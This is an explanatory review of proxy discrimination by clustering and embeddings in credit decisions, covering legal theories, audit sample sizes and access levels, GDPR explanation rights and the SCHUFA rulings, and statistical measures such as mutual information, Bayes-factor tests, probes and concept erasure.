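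Prince and Schwarcz consider unintentional proxy discrimination "virtually inevitable" when the law forbids an AI system to use a characteristic that contains predictive information unavailable elsewhere. Their argument applies to systems trained to predict an outcome. K-means can still produce a proxy by accident, although it isn't optimized to find one, and the lender may then discover that the proxy is useful.

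Hellman objects that Prince and Schwarcz's theory misses redlining by algorithm. A bank's model that has no data on race may use zip code to predict repayment and exclude many Black and Latino borrowers. Zip code would still predict repayment after accounting for race, because it also reflects income and wealth. Hellman takes the theory to require that *all* of a proxy's predictive power come from the protected characteristic, which would rule out zip code. But Prince and Schwarcz's definition says "at least in part", so the theory could cover zip code if some of its predictive power came from race.

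Other theories define a proxy by history or intention. Gabrielle Johnson, whose work Hellman discusses, calls a feature a proxy if past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does. This definition covers zip codes in segregated cities but probably not the Facebook group, since people with a genetic risk would form support groups even in a society that had never discriminated against them. Under a theory based on intention, such as the one in *Feeney*, neither is a proxy, and almost no feature in machine learning would be.

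Hellman thinks each theory captures a real use of the word "proxy", and that the important question is whether the law should treat a feature as if it were the protected characteristic. In Hellman's view, it should when the characteristic helps cause the decision and using the feature expresses something similar to using the characteristic. Marking down graduates of Wellesley, a well-known women's college, expresses much the same thing as marking down women. Zip code is a less clear case, because what its use expresses depends on how widely people associate it with the history of redlining.

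Hellman does not apply this account to clusters. Because it depends on social meaning, and a label such as "segment_4" means nothing to most people, the label might not count as a proxy even if everyone in the segment were Black. Swisher's proposal would avoid this problem by presuming discrimination whenever the statistical dependence between a classification and a protected characteristic exceeds a set threshold, but legislators would still have to choose the threshold.

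*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that no technical method can settle such choices, and that programmers who decide which variables are "racial" are making a political judgement that once belonged to judges, often by intuition. The article also questions whether anyone can separate race from its proxies, because US officials have long used features such as ancestry, religion and birthplace to decide a person's race.

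### Criticism of the "but for" question

The same doubt affects the question the House of Lords asked in *James*. It is easy to imagine the swimmer as a woman of the same age, because the pension rule depended only on age and sex. It is much harder to say whether a customer would be in the lender's cluster but for being from an immigrant community. If the customer's ethnicity changes but the spending record doesn't, k-means will assign the customer to the same cluster. If the customer's family, neighbourhood and transfers abroad change too, the cluster may well change, but it is then unclear whether this is still the same person.

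Weerts and colleagues summarise two kinds of criticism. Some critics object on practical grounds that nobody can change a person's race or sex in an experiment and observe the result. Others argue that race and sex are social constructs, and that analysts misrepresent them by treating each as a single attribute that can be switched while everything else stays fixed. The philosopher Lily Hu, for instance, argues that some of the correlations that machine learning finds are part of what being Black consists of in a society. On that view, a cluster built from such correlations may be closer to race itself than to a proxy for it.

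Defenders reply that an auditor who asks the "but for" question must state exactly which cause of the unfavourable treatment they mean. Courts also continue to compare claimants with hypothetical people who lack the protected characteristic. Hellman suggests a practical way to avoid part of the dispute. If the law treats a proxy as though it were the protected characteristic, a court need not decide whether a feature is, say, a proxy for disability or an aspect of it.

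### Design choices and groups without a name

Another approach is to examine what the firm did when it built the system. In *From Estimation to Discrimination*, Sargeant (2026) distinguishes uncertainty due to irreducible chance from uncertainty due to incomplete knowledge and the developers' design choices. Sargeant argues that those choices can cause both direct and indirect discrimination, and that courts should give them more weight instead of treating machine learning as a black box or judging it only by its outputs.

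This approach suits clustering, which depends on many such choices. A court could ask why the lender gave transfers abroad as much weight as income, and whether it had tried a version that separated the groups less. However, Sargeant's argument is about predictions, which a court can check against what later happened, and clusters can't be checked that way.

All these approaches assume that the people at a disadvantage belong to a protected group, but some clusters match no such group. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, Wachter (2022) gives the examples of dog owners, video gamers and "sad teens", as well as groups defined by mouse movements or web traffic that no human could describe. The law does not protect these groups unless somebody can connect them to a listed ground, which Wachter considers rare in practice. Sargeant and Magnusson describe a lender that rejects people for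 using an Android phone. The phone may indicate a low income, but poverty is not a protected characteristic in the UK.

Wachter thinks such connections are rare, while Prince and Schwarcz think proxies are inevitable. These views seem to conflict, but they can be partly reconciled. Prince and Schwarcz are concerned with protected characteristics that help to predict an outcome, and many learned groups have little to do with those characteristics. A connection can also exist in the data without anyone being able to prove it.

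Wachter argues that the law should protect algorithmic groups anyway, because membership is in practice as hard to escape as an inborn characteristic. People do not know which group they are in and cannot see what put them there, and the criteria may change. Under current law, this argument would not help a customer whose cluster matches no listed ground, and the Court of Justice has long resisted adding new grounds to the list.

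## What must be in place before such discrimination can be detected?

Customers whose cluster matches a protected ground still have to find out that the cluster exists. People often notice discrimination by humans because of a remark, or because they can compare their treatment with that of others. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue that automated decisions give their victims no such signal.

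Wachter and colleagues note that people must experience or expect unequal treatment before they bring a claim. An employee sees colleagues get promoted, and a shopper can compare prices in a supermarket. But people online don't see the job advertisements that a system shows only to others, and a customer who pays 9% interest doesn't know that the lender charges someone else 7%. Wachter and colleagues contrast this with an employer who hires only people taller than 1.80 metres. Applicants know the rule, and anyone can use height statistics to show that it excludes more women than men. People in a learned group don't know the rule or who else is in the group.

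The argument is strongest for offers that people never see. A refused loan applicant at least knows about the refusal, and the reason may be just as hidden when a prejudiced loan officer decides as when an algorithm does. But the applicant lacks a comparison with other applicants, which usually only the lender or an auditor can make.

### Six conditions

An auditor can detect the discrimination only under certain conditions.

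| Condition | What goes unseen without it |
|---|---|
| The auditor has named the protected ground to test | A gap on any ground that nobody thought of testing |
| The auditor knows or can estimate who belongs to the group | The whole gap, because nobody can count refusals by group |
| The auditor has the learned variable or can recompute it | Which variable the gap comes from |
| The auditor can run the system on changed inputs | Whether the variable causes refusals or merely accompanies them |
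| There are enough cases | Small gaps, and gaps that affect small groups |
| The firm has kept the version that made the decisions | Discrimination by a model that the firm has since replaced |

The choice of ground matters because a cluster can be balanced on one ground and very unbalanced on another. If the lender's cluster holds 15% of its female customers and 15% of its male customers, an audit for sex will find nothing, even if the cluster holds 60% of its customers from an ethnic minority. But testing every ground increases the chance of false alarms. The nine characteristics in the UK's Equality Act can be tested singly or in 36 pairs, which makes 45 possible tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a completely fair system will produce about two false alarms on average.

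Group membership is often the hardest condition to meet, because many firms don't record ethnicity or religion and estimates contain errors.

Firms can easily fail to keep the version of a model that they used for a past decision. Suppose the lender repeats its clustering every month. K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so "Cluster 2" in June may contain quite different people from "Cluster 2" in March. To reproduce a refusal from March, an auditor needs the cluster centres and credit policy from March, and the customer's spending record as it stood then. The auditor also needs the averages and standard deviations that the lender used to standardise the columns, since a change of scale alone can move people between clusters. If the lender has kept only its current version, the auditor will be testing a different model from the one the lender used to refuse the people who complained.

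### Two worlds with the same refusals

Even a perfect count of refusals by group doesn't show whether the cluster is related to repayment. A hypothetical lender could have the same 10,000 customers, the same cluster and the same refusals in either of two cases. The cluster might reflect where people buy groceries, which has nothing to do with repayment here. Or it might reflect past arrears, because customers who fell behind paid late fees that appear in their spending records.

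| | Spending habits | Past arrears |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in the protected group | 22% | 22% |
| Refusals among everyone else | 10.75% | 10.75% |
| Past arrears, customers in the cluster | 13% | 60% |
| Past arrears, customers outside the cluster | 13% | 5% |
| Later defaults, accepted customers in the cluster | 5% | 14% |
| Later defaults, accepted customers outside the cluster | 5% | 4% |

An auditor who has only the refusal rates can't tell which of the two worlds is the real one, however many applicants the data cover. The cluster labels don't help either, because in both worlds the lender refuses 30% of applicants in the cluster and 10% of the others.

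An auditor could distinguish the two worlds using each customer's payment history or the spending columns that set the cluster apart. The later repayments of accepted customers would also help, although nobody knows whether the refused customers would have repaid. An auditor who can run the system on changed inputs can also delete the late fees from some customers' records. Many of these customers should then leave the cluster in the arrears world, and almost none should in the other.

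The protected group is equally worse off in both cases, so a claimant could show a disadvantage in either, but the lender's defence depends on what the cluster reflects. If it reflects grocery shopping, the lender has no good reason to treat its members more strictly. If it reflects arrears, the lender has a reason, but it doesn't apply to the 600 of the 1,500 people in the cluster who were never in arrears.

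### How many cases are enough?

The lender has 10,000 decisions, but an outsider may have only those that customers volunteer. A standard formula gives the number of people needed from each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% risk of reporting a gap where none exists. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a gap of this size if it exists. For refusal rates of 22% and 10.75%, the calculation is:

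n = 7.84 × (0.1716 + 0.0959) / 0.01266 ≈ 166

The auditor therefore needs 332 people, half of them from the protected group, and one audit in five would still miss the gap. Most complications raise the number:

| What the auditor does | People needed in total |
|---|---|
| Compares equal numbers from both groups | 332 |
| Does the same, but runs 45 tests and keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% | about 710 |
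| Does the same as in the first row, but the gap is half as wide | about 1,160 |
| Draws customers at random, and the group makes up 20% of them | about 610 |
| Draws customers at random, and the group makes up 2% of them | about 5,400 |

Combining two protected grounds quickly produces small groups. If a minority makes up 20% of customers and 10% of its members are disabled, disabled members of the minority make up 2% of all customers.

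The auditor needs an even larger sample to test whether the disparity on one ground is worse in combination with another. Suppose the lender refuses 25% of the women in the protected group, 19% of the men in it, and 10.75% of both women and men outside it. The gap between the group and everyone else is then 14.25 percentage points for women and 8.25 for men. Detecting that 6-point difference takes about 1,160 people in each of the four combinations of sex and group, or about 4,650 in total.

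Simulations by Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, suggest that small audits can be even less reliable than the formula implies. The researchers trained a model to predict reoffending among people released on parole in the US state of Georgia. It labelled Black people as future reoffenders about 7 percentage points more often than white people. They then gave simulated auditors smaller and smaller samples. More than 10% of the estimates from 1,000 records, and 25% of those from 500, pointed to a disadvantage for white people instead.

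A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that random sampling would reverse the result about 1% of the time with 1,000 records and 5% with 500. The simulation also retrained the model on different data each time, so part of the variation probably reflects differences between models. An auditor of one fixed model may therefore get more reliable results than these figures suggest.

Even with enough records, an audit can fail if columns are missing. Zaccour and colleagues also tested a model that predicts public health insurance coverage from 19 columns. The simulated auditors' estimates became unreliable when the records they used to query the model lacked only the two or three least important columns. Where the true disparity was large, missing columns made it look smaller. This is a particular problem for learned variables, because their link with a protected ground can come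 from many weak columns. A firm that removes the columns it considers unimportant, perhaps to protect privacy, may remove much of that link from the auditor's data.

Firms sometimes offer synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the real ones. In the simulations, these consistently hid disparities, and one method made every model look fair. Real counts with a little random noise worked much better. Zaccour and colleagues found that they could protect individuals' privacy and still show disparities accurately, as long as the sample wasn't too small.

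### Outside and inside access

Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare three levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only query a system and observe its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the system's inner workings, such as weights and internal features. Outside-the-box access covers the code, data, documentation and the firm's own evaluations. At the lender, these would mean, respectively, submitting test applications, inspecting the cluster centres, and reading the logs of discarded clusterings.

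*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum that an audit needs, because it provides evidence about the specific system being audited. But test applications reveal the true gap in refusal rates only if they resemble real ones. *P2NIA* (2025) shows that an auditor who doesn't know the distribution of a platform's data gets a biased estimate. For example, if only 20% of the profiles an auditor invents for the protected group fall into the lender's cluster, when the true share is 60%, the lender would refuse 14% of these profiles and the gap would appear to be about 3 points instead of 11.

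In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much access to a model's internals helps an audit by training small neural networks to act as auditors. In one experiment, the networks estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions in 1,650 small models. Making more queries, up to 100 per estimate, reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the auditing network was reasonably large. Access to the models' internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap can be calculated from the models' outputs alone.

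The result was very different in a second experiment, where the developer sometimes cheated by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditing network that received only the final prediction could not detect this. Its AUC stayed at 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Access to the raw score and all the internal layers raised the average AUC to about 0.69, which is still far from reliable, although auditors with more data did better than this average.

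*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* claims that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. The second experiment qualifies this claim, which is true only if the firm answers the auditor with the same system it uses for customers. If the firm has kept the old version of the system, an auditor could check this by resubmitting old applications and comparing the answers with the letters customers received.

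Goyal and colleagues used simple models with five inputs and artificial data, so their exact figures won't carry over to a bank. They also didn't test whether an auditor could trace a gap to a learned variable, the task for which outside access is weakest. An auditor who can only submit test applications could confirm the lender's 11-point gap without discovering that the lender uses clusters.

Access to a system's internals is more useful when the system has parts that can be examined separately. Wachter and colleagues cite a case about public housing in Hungary, in which the authorities could split a complex system into separate policies and examine each one. An auditor could do the same with the lender's clustering and credit policy, but not with a neural network that scores a whole embedding at once.

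Some audits have succeeded with little access. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated a tax authority algorithm for detecting childcare allowance fraud. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the Institute had only counts of correct and incorrect decisions for each group and could not query the model. Its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. In France, the campaign group La Quadrature du Net knew how the family allowance fund's fraud model worked but had no data or query access. It rebuilt the model and tested it on invented typical claimants. A k-means model is harder to rebuild, because an outsider without the customer data and the starting centres may get different clusters.

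### The right to an explanation

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a customer in the EU can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, without first showing any sign of discrimination. In *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, a commentary on German credit scoring cases, Janal (2026) identifies three central judgments from 2023 and 2025 in which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) limited what credit bureaus may do and strengthened people's rights to information.

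In one of them, a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that a firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the person how different data would have changed the result.

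The court also ruled that a firm that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to a court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't impose a general rule denying access to trade secrets.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied these principles to the credit bureau SCHUFA in four judgments of 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that SCHUFA won all four appeals, so a court in Dresden must hear the cases again, but that the court's reasoning favours consumers on several points. SCHUFA must disclose its rating for every type of data and the weight each rating carried if the score was decisive in a bank's or shop's decision to accept or reject the person. It can't refuse just by calling the method a business secret. The judges also named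 six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to pay by comparing them with groups of people who had similar data in the past. This resembles the lender's use of clusters, though SCHUFA's groups may not come from unsupervised learning. Its data include date of birth, gender and sometimes address, and the parties dispute how much each affects the scores. An explanation of these weights could therefore show whether a protected ground or an obvious proxy counted against someone.

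The German judges doubted whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), warns that the judgments set a dangerous course, even though SCHUFA is already replacing the scoring model they concerned.

The more basic limit for someone who suspects discrimination is that the right covers only their own data. The lender might have to tell a customer that she would have got the loan if she had made no transfers abroad. That would be a strong hint of a proxy for ethnicity, but she would not learn from it that 1,200 of the 1,500 people in her cluster belong to the same minority.

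Customers could each request their own data and pool the answers. About 330 people would be enough to detect the lender's gap if they were typical of their groups, but refused customers are more likely to volunteer, which could distort both groups' refusal rates. A firm might also object to organised requests. In March 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on abusive access requests in a German case, *Brillen Rottler*, which Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of European Union issued judgment clarifying abusive data access* (2026) summarises.

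### Who has to prove what

According to Wachter and colleagues, a claimant under EU discrimination law must first show that harm has occurred or is likely, that it significantly affects a protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared with the harm to others in a similar situation. The burden of proof then shifts to the firm, which must justify its practice or refute the claim.

A refusal letter is enough to show the harm. To show the other elements of discrimination, the customer would need figures on other customers, which only the lender has. EU law also sets no threshold for how large a gap between groups must be to shift the burden of proof to the lender. Courts decide this case by case, so a statistically significant result from 332 people would not guarantee that the burden shifts.

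Wachter and colleagues propose that courts and firms adopt a standard set of statistics as a starting point and leave their interpretation to judges. Without a standard set, they warn, firms could choose whichever measure of fairness makes their systems look best.

A firm's failure to explain a decision can help the claimant. Kelly-Lyth cites a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that an employer's failure to explain why it hired one candidate can be relevant to another candidate's claim of direct discrimination. By analogy, a court might more readily presume discrimination if a lender refused to explain its clusters. But the customer would still need a reason to suspect discrimination and ask for an explanation. Kelly-Lyth therefore also proposes that legislators require firms to assess the impact of their algorithms, which could produce evidence before anyone complains.

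## How is it measured whether a variable tracks a protected ground?

An auditor who has the lender's cluster labels and knows who belongs to the protected group can measure a cluster's proxy capacity, or how well it reveals group membership. Different measures can give very different impressions of the same variable.

### Four numbers for one cluster

The simplest measures are two shares. The protected group makes up 80% of the cluster (1,200 of 1,500 customers), and the cluster contains 60% of the group (1,200 of 2,000). These shares would be unremarkable if the group also made up 80% of all customers and the cluster also contained 60% of customers outside the group, but the group makes up only 20% of all customers, and the cluster contains only 3.75% of those outside the group.

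Correlation combines all of this into one number, 0.63. It suits a yes/no column or a score, but not a column of several cluster labels, because k-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily. It measures only straight-line relationships, so if a group is common in the middle of a scale and rare at both ends, the correlation can be zero. Rank correlation, which Bingham and colleagues used for their self-organising maps, can miss the same pattern.

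Mutual information has neither limitation. It measures how far the auditor's uncertainty about group membership falls, on average, when the auditor learns the value of the variable. If a share p of some set of people belongs to the group, the uncertainty in bits is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For all customers, p is 0.2 and H is 0.72. Inside the cluster p is 0.8 and H is again 0.72, while outside it p is 0.094 and H is 0.45. The average H after learning whether a customer is in the cluster is 0.15 × 0.72 + 0.85 × 0.45 = 0.49 bits, so the mutual information is 0.72 − 0.49 = 0.23 bits, about a third of the original uncertainty.

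All of that reduction comes from people outside the cluster. A set of people that is 80% protected is exactly as mixed as one that is 20% protected, so learning that a customer is in the cluster reverses the best guess about whether they are protected but does not change the uncertainty. The lender refuses people in the cluster more often, and an average over all customers is a poor measure of how much cluster membership reveals about them.

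The problem is worse for small clusters. The table compares the lender's cluster with one of only 50 people, all from the protected group.

| Measure | Lender's cluster | Cluster of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the cluster that belongs to the group | 80% | 100% |
| Share of the group that is in the cluster | 60% | 2.5% |
| Correlation | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Mutual information | 0.23 bits | 0.01 bits |

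The small cluster meets the UK courts' test of exact correspondence, but an auditor who screened variables by correlation or mutual information would probably miss it.

### Sex and race in the Adult census data

Weerts and colleagues calculated the mutual information of sex and race with six other columns in Adult, a widely used dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census.

| Column | Mutual information with sex | Mutual information with race |
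|---|---|---|
| Relationship to the householder | 0.271 | 0.017 |
| Marital status | 0.112 | 0.012 |
| Occupation | 0.099 | 0.012 |
| Type of employer | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| Education | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Native country | 0.002 | 0.094 |

They describe the scale as running from 0 to 1 and remark that no score comes close to 1, which makes the scores look weaker than they are. Their published counts give the relationship column's score of 0.271 only with natural logarithms, and on that scale a column that predicted sex perfectly would score 0.64. Relationship therefore removes about 43% of the uncertainty about sex, more than the lender's cluster removes about its protected group. Native country removes about 17% of the uncertainty about race.

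They then looked at the counts behind the two highest scores. For sex, these were:

| Relationship | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1 | 19,715 |
| Wife | 2,328 | 3 |
| Unmarried | 3,928 | 1,197 |
| Own child | 3,376 | 4,205 |
| Other relative | 689 | 817 |
| Not in family | 5,870 | 6,713 |

"Husband" and "wife" reveal sex almost perfectly and cover 45% of the people in the data. Three of the other four values reveal very little. The score of 0.271 is an average of these very different cases.

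For race, they showed two countries:

| Race | Laos | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 23 | 429 |
| Black | 0 | 4,269 |
| White | 0 | 38,493 |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 0 | 452 |
| Other | 0 | 189 |

The value "Laos" predicts race perfectly in this dataset, but it applies to only 23 people, so it barely affects the average. Weerts and colleagues also warn that a result from one population may not hold in another. For instance, who chooses an insurer depends on the advertising people see and the policies on offer, so a column could be a proxy for a protected ground among that insurer's customers but not in the country as a whole.

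### Finding the most revealing region

In November 2026 Sharma proposed the distributional proxy test, which avoids averaging. The auditor divides the variable into regions. If the variable is a column of categories, each category is a region. If it is a numerical score, the regions could be ten bands with equal numbers of people. The auditor then finds the region where the protected group's share is highest and compares that share with a threshold.

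The threshold comes from Bayes' rule. If π is the group's share of all customers, the odds that a random customer belongs to the group are π/(1 − π), which for the lender is 2,000 to 8,000, or 0.25. Inside the cluster the odds are 1,200 to 300, or 4. The ratio of the second odds to the first, 16, is called the Bayes factor, B. It also equals the share of group members who are in the cluster, 60%, divided by the share of other customers who are, 3.75%.

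If an auditor decides how large a Bayes factor is acceptable, the threshold T for the group's share follows:

T / (1 − T) = B × π / (1 − π), so T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Sharma uses B = 19 as an illustration. With π = 0.2, the threshold T is 3.8 / 4.6, or 82.6%, and the lender's cluster, at 80%, falls just below it. The cluster would reach the threshold if it held 252 people from outside the group instead of 300. With B = 10, the threshold would be 71%, and the test would flag the cluster.

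A simpler rule would flag any region where at least 95% of people belong to the group. The table shows why Sharma rejects it.

| Group's share of all customers | Bayes factor needed to reach 95% | Threshold with B = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.75 | 98.7% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% |
| 20% | 76 | 82.6% |
| 3% | 614 | 37% |

Suppose that 300 of the lender's 10,000 customers belong to a small religious minority, and a cluster contains all of them. The fixed rule would not flag the cluster if it also contained as few as 16 of the other 9,700 customers. A lower threshold for rare groups could flag it, but most people in a flagged cluster might then not belong to the group.

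Sharma tested the method on 10,000 artificial records in which 20% of people belonged to the protected group. The tests used three kinds of feature. The group's share rose smoothly along the first kind and jumped in one band near the middle of the second. The third was a yes/no feature that was "yes" for 1% of people. The table gives the results when the most revealing region had a true Bayes factor of 40.

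| Pattern | Highest share in a region | Mutual information (at most 0.50) | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth rise | 0.89 | 0.263 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Pocket in the middle | 0.86 | 0.126 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Rare value | 0.85 | 0.012 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The first measure exceeds the threshold of 0.826 for all three patterns, while the other measures vary widely. The test is slightly conservative, since features with a true Bayes factor of exactly 19 scored between 0.74 and 0.81 and so were not flagged.

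The experiment favors the test in two ways. First, the pocket coincides with one of the ten bands. If it were split evenly between two adjacent bands, the group's share in each would be only about 52%, and the test would miss it. Sharma acknowledges this weakness and suggests overlapping bands, which require many more comparisons. Second, the AUC used for comparison detects the pocket poorly because it is calculated by ranking people by the raw value of the feature. A model that could learn where the pocket lies would reach an AUC of about 0.72 instead of 0.52.

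On the Adult data, with B = 19, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for men and "wife" for women. Its advantage over mutual information is clearest for race. "Born in the United States" has more mutual information with being an Asian or Pacific Islander than "born in China" or "born in India" has, because American birth lowers the probability of being in that group and applies to a very large number of people. Sharma's test did not flag American birth, but it flagged nine other birthplaces. It also flagged the Dominican Republic as a proxy for the racial category "other", although only 20% of the 103 people born there were in that category. A court that requires exact correspondence would give such a result little weight.

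In a second public dataset, of Californians' incomes in 2018, Sharma set B at 3 and found that having no high-school diploma was a proxy for "some other race". People in that group made up at least 29% of those without a diploma, above the threshold of 28%. With B = 19, the threshold would have been about 72%, far above 29%, and having no diploma would not have counted as a proxy.

In many cases the result therefore depends on the choice of B, which Sharma leaves to the firm. One suggestion is to use the Bayes factors of features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points, but this would build current practice into the threshold. Sharma works for Upstart, a US lending platform that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. One of these methods alters a flagged feature instead of deleting it. In the Californian data, one version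 cut the highest share from 29% to 16% and kept about three quarters of the feature's contribution to accuracy. But it is trained to minimise an approximation of the test statistic, so passing the test afterwards is not independent evidence.

The test also examines one feature at a time, as Sharma acknowledges, so it can miss complex proxies. For example, an embedding might consist of 192 independent numbers, with the protected group averaging a tenth of a standard deviation higher than everyone else on each. If the group makes up 20% of customers, it makes up about 23% of the top tenth on any one number, a difference too small to be flagged at any sensible threshold. But it makes up about 70% of the top tenth on the combination of all 192 that best separates the group from everyone else.

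### Probes

A probe can find that combination. It is a small model, often logistic regression, that learns to predict group membership from the embeddings. The auditor trains it on some of the people whose membership is known and measures its AUC on the rest. In the example above, a probe given one number would reach an AUC of 0.53, and an ideal probe given all 192 would reach 0.84.

The same method works on ordinary columns. For the former boys' school, Weerts and colleagues suggest training a decision tree to predict sex from the school attended and the years since graduation. They recommend the same type of model as the audited system, so that the probe can find any kind of pattern the system could use. If a lender feeds its embeddings to a neural network, for example, a logistic regression would be a poor probe.

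There is some evidence that a high probe score signals a practical risk. Ceccon and colleagues changed every favourable label in the disadvantaged group's training data to an unfavourable one, trained a model without the protected characteristic, and compared how often it correctly identified deserving members of each group. In the Adult data, where their classifiers predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93, the gap between men and women grew from 8 to 55 percentage points. In employment data, where the AUC for ethnicity was only 0.68, the gap grew from 5 to 9 points. When they removed the strongest proxies one by one, the corrupted labels had less effect. A model can learn a prejudice against a group from its labels only if the protected characteristic is recoverable.

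A high probe score still doesn't show that the information affects the system's output. The probe is trained on group labels that the system never had, and it can use any part of the embedding. If the lender's default model used only 20 of the 192 numbers, a probe could score well using only the other 172. The chest X-ray models whose diagnoses barely depended on the linear signal for sex are a similar case.

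### Control tasks and memorisation

Flexible probes can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with probes that predicted each word's part of speech from a language model's embeddings. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 31. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels.

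| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Same network with 10 hidden units instead of 1,000 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes look equally good without the control, which measures how much the network could have memorised. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports the same general pattern of high selectivity for linear probes and low selectivity for non-linear ones. The control is still standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines selectivity in the same way.

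An auditor of customer data has to adapt Hewitt and Liang's control, which works because the same words appear in both the training and the test data. If a lender has one embedding per customer and tests the probe on new customers, random labels will give an AUC of about 0.5 whatever the probe memorised. But if the lender stores a new embedding every month and the auditor splits the records at random, the same customer will appear in both the training and the test data. The probe can then learn to identify individuals rather than what members of the group have in common. Giving each customer the same random label on all their records would expose this mistake, and keeping all of a customer's records in the same set would fix it.

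Selectivity also matters less to an auditor than to a linguist studying whether a model represents grammar in an accessible form. The auditor wants to know whether a later system could recover the protected characteristic at all, and such a system can use a complicated pattern as well as a simple one if the pattern holds for new customers.

### What a low score means

A probe that fails to detect a protected ground provides weaker evidence than one that detects it. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on a different use of probes, notes that when a linear probe fails, it shows only that no linear rule works at the point in the network where the researcher looked.

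A probe can also score poorly because of the sample. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, probed six language models for gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence contained an explicit marker, such as "he" or "she", the AUC was 1.00 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30% of sentences contained one, the AUC for the same models fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

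Most of that fall follows from how AUC is calculated, since it compares pairs of sentences, one from each group. When 30% of sentences have markers, both sentences in a pair have one 9% of the time, and exactly one does 42% of the time. A perfect probe ranks all of these pairs correctly. In the remaining 49%, neither sentence has a marker, so the probe can only guess. The best possible AUC is therefore 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.49/2 = 0.755.

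By the same arithmetic, if only 30% of customers make payments that reveal their religion, no probe can exceed 0.755, even if it identifies the religion of all those customers with certainty. An auditor who read 0.755 as a moderate risk for everyone would underestimate the risk for those 30% and overestimate it for the rest.

In small samples, chance can hide such a signal completely. With 50 people from each group, AUC varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a result of 0.55 is compatible with either no signal or a considerable one. Hai and Li argue that such a result should be reported as "underpowered", not "unbiased".

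### Removing one direction

A firm that finds a protected characteristic in its embeddings may try to erase it. An early method for word embeddings treated the direction from "she" to "he" as gender and removed the component along it from the vectors of gender-neutral words. "Nurse" was then no closer to "she" than to "he", so the embeddings no longer showed bias by that measure.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender information remained after treatment. They took the 500 words with the strongest male bias and the 500 with the strongest female bias in the original embeddings, and ran k-means with two clusters on the treated versions. The clusters matched the original gender bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before treatment. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words identified the gender association of 4,000 others with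 88.9% accuracy. The treatment had barely changed the distances between neutral words, so "nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Both tests used the most biased words in the vocabulary, so the figures don't apply to an average word.

An embedding can still reveal sex after every linear signal of it has been removed. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, with women split equally between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men split equally between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Women and men have the same average, and a linear probe does no better than chance. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so a small neural network could identify everyone's sex.

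Later methods aimed to remove non-linear signals too, with mixed success. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested several of them with non-linear probes, using biographies labelled by gender and social media posts labelled by race. Even after the best of these methods was applied, the probes were 8 to 14 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the larger group. Their own method brought the probes close to that baseline but made the embeddings somewhat less useful for other tasks.

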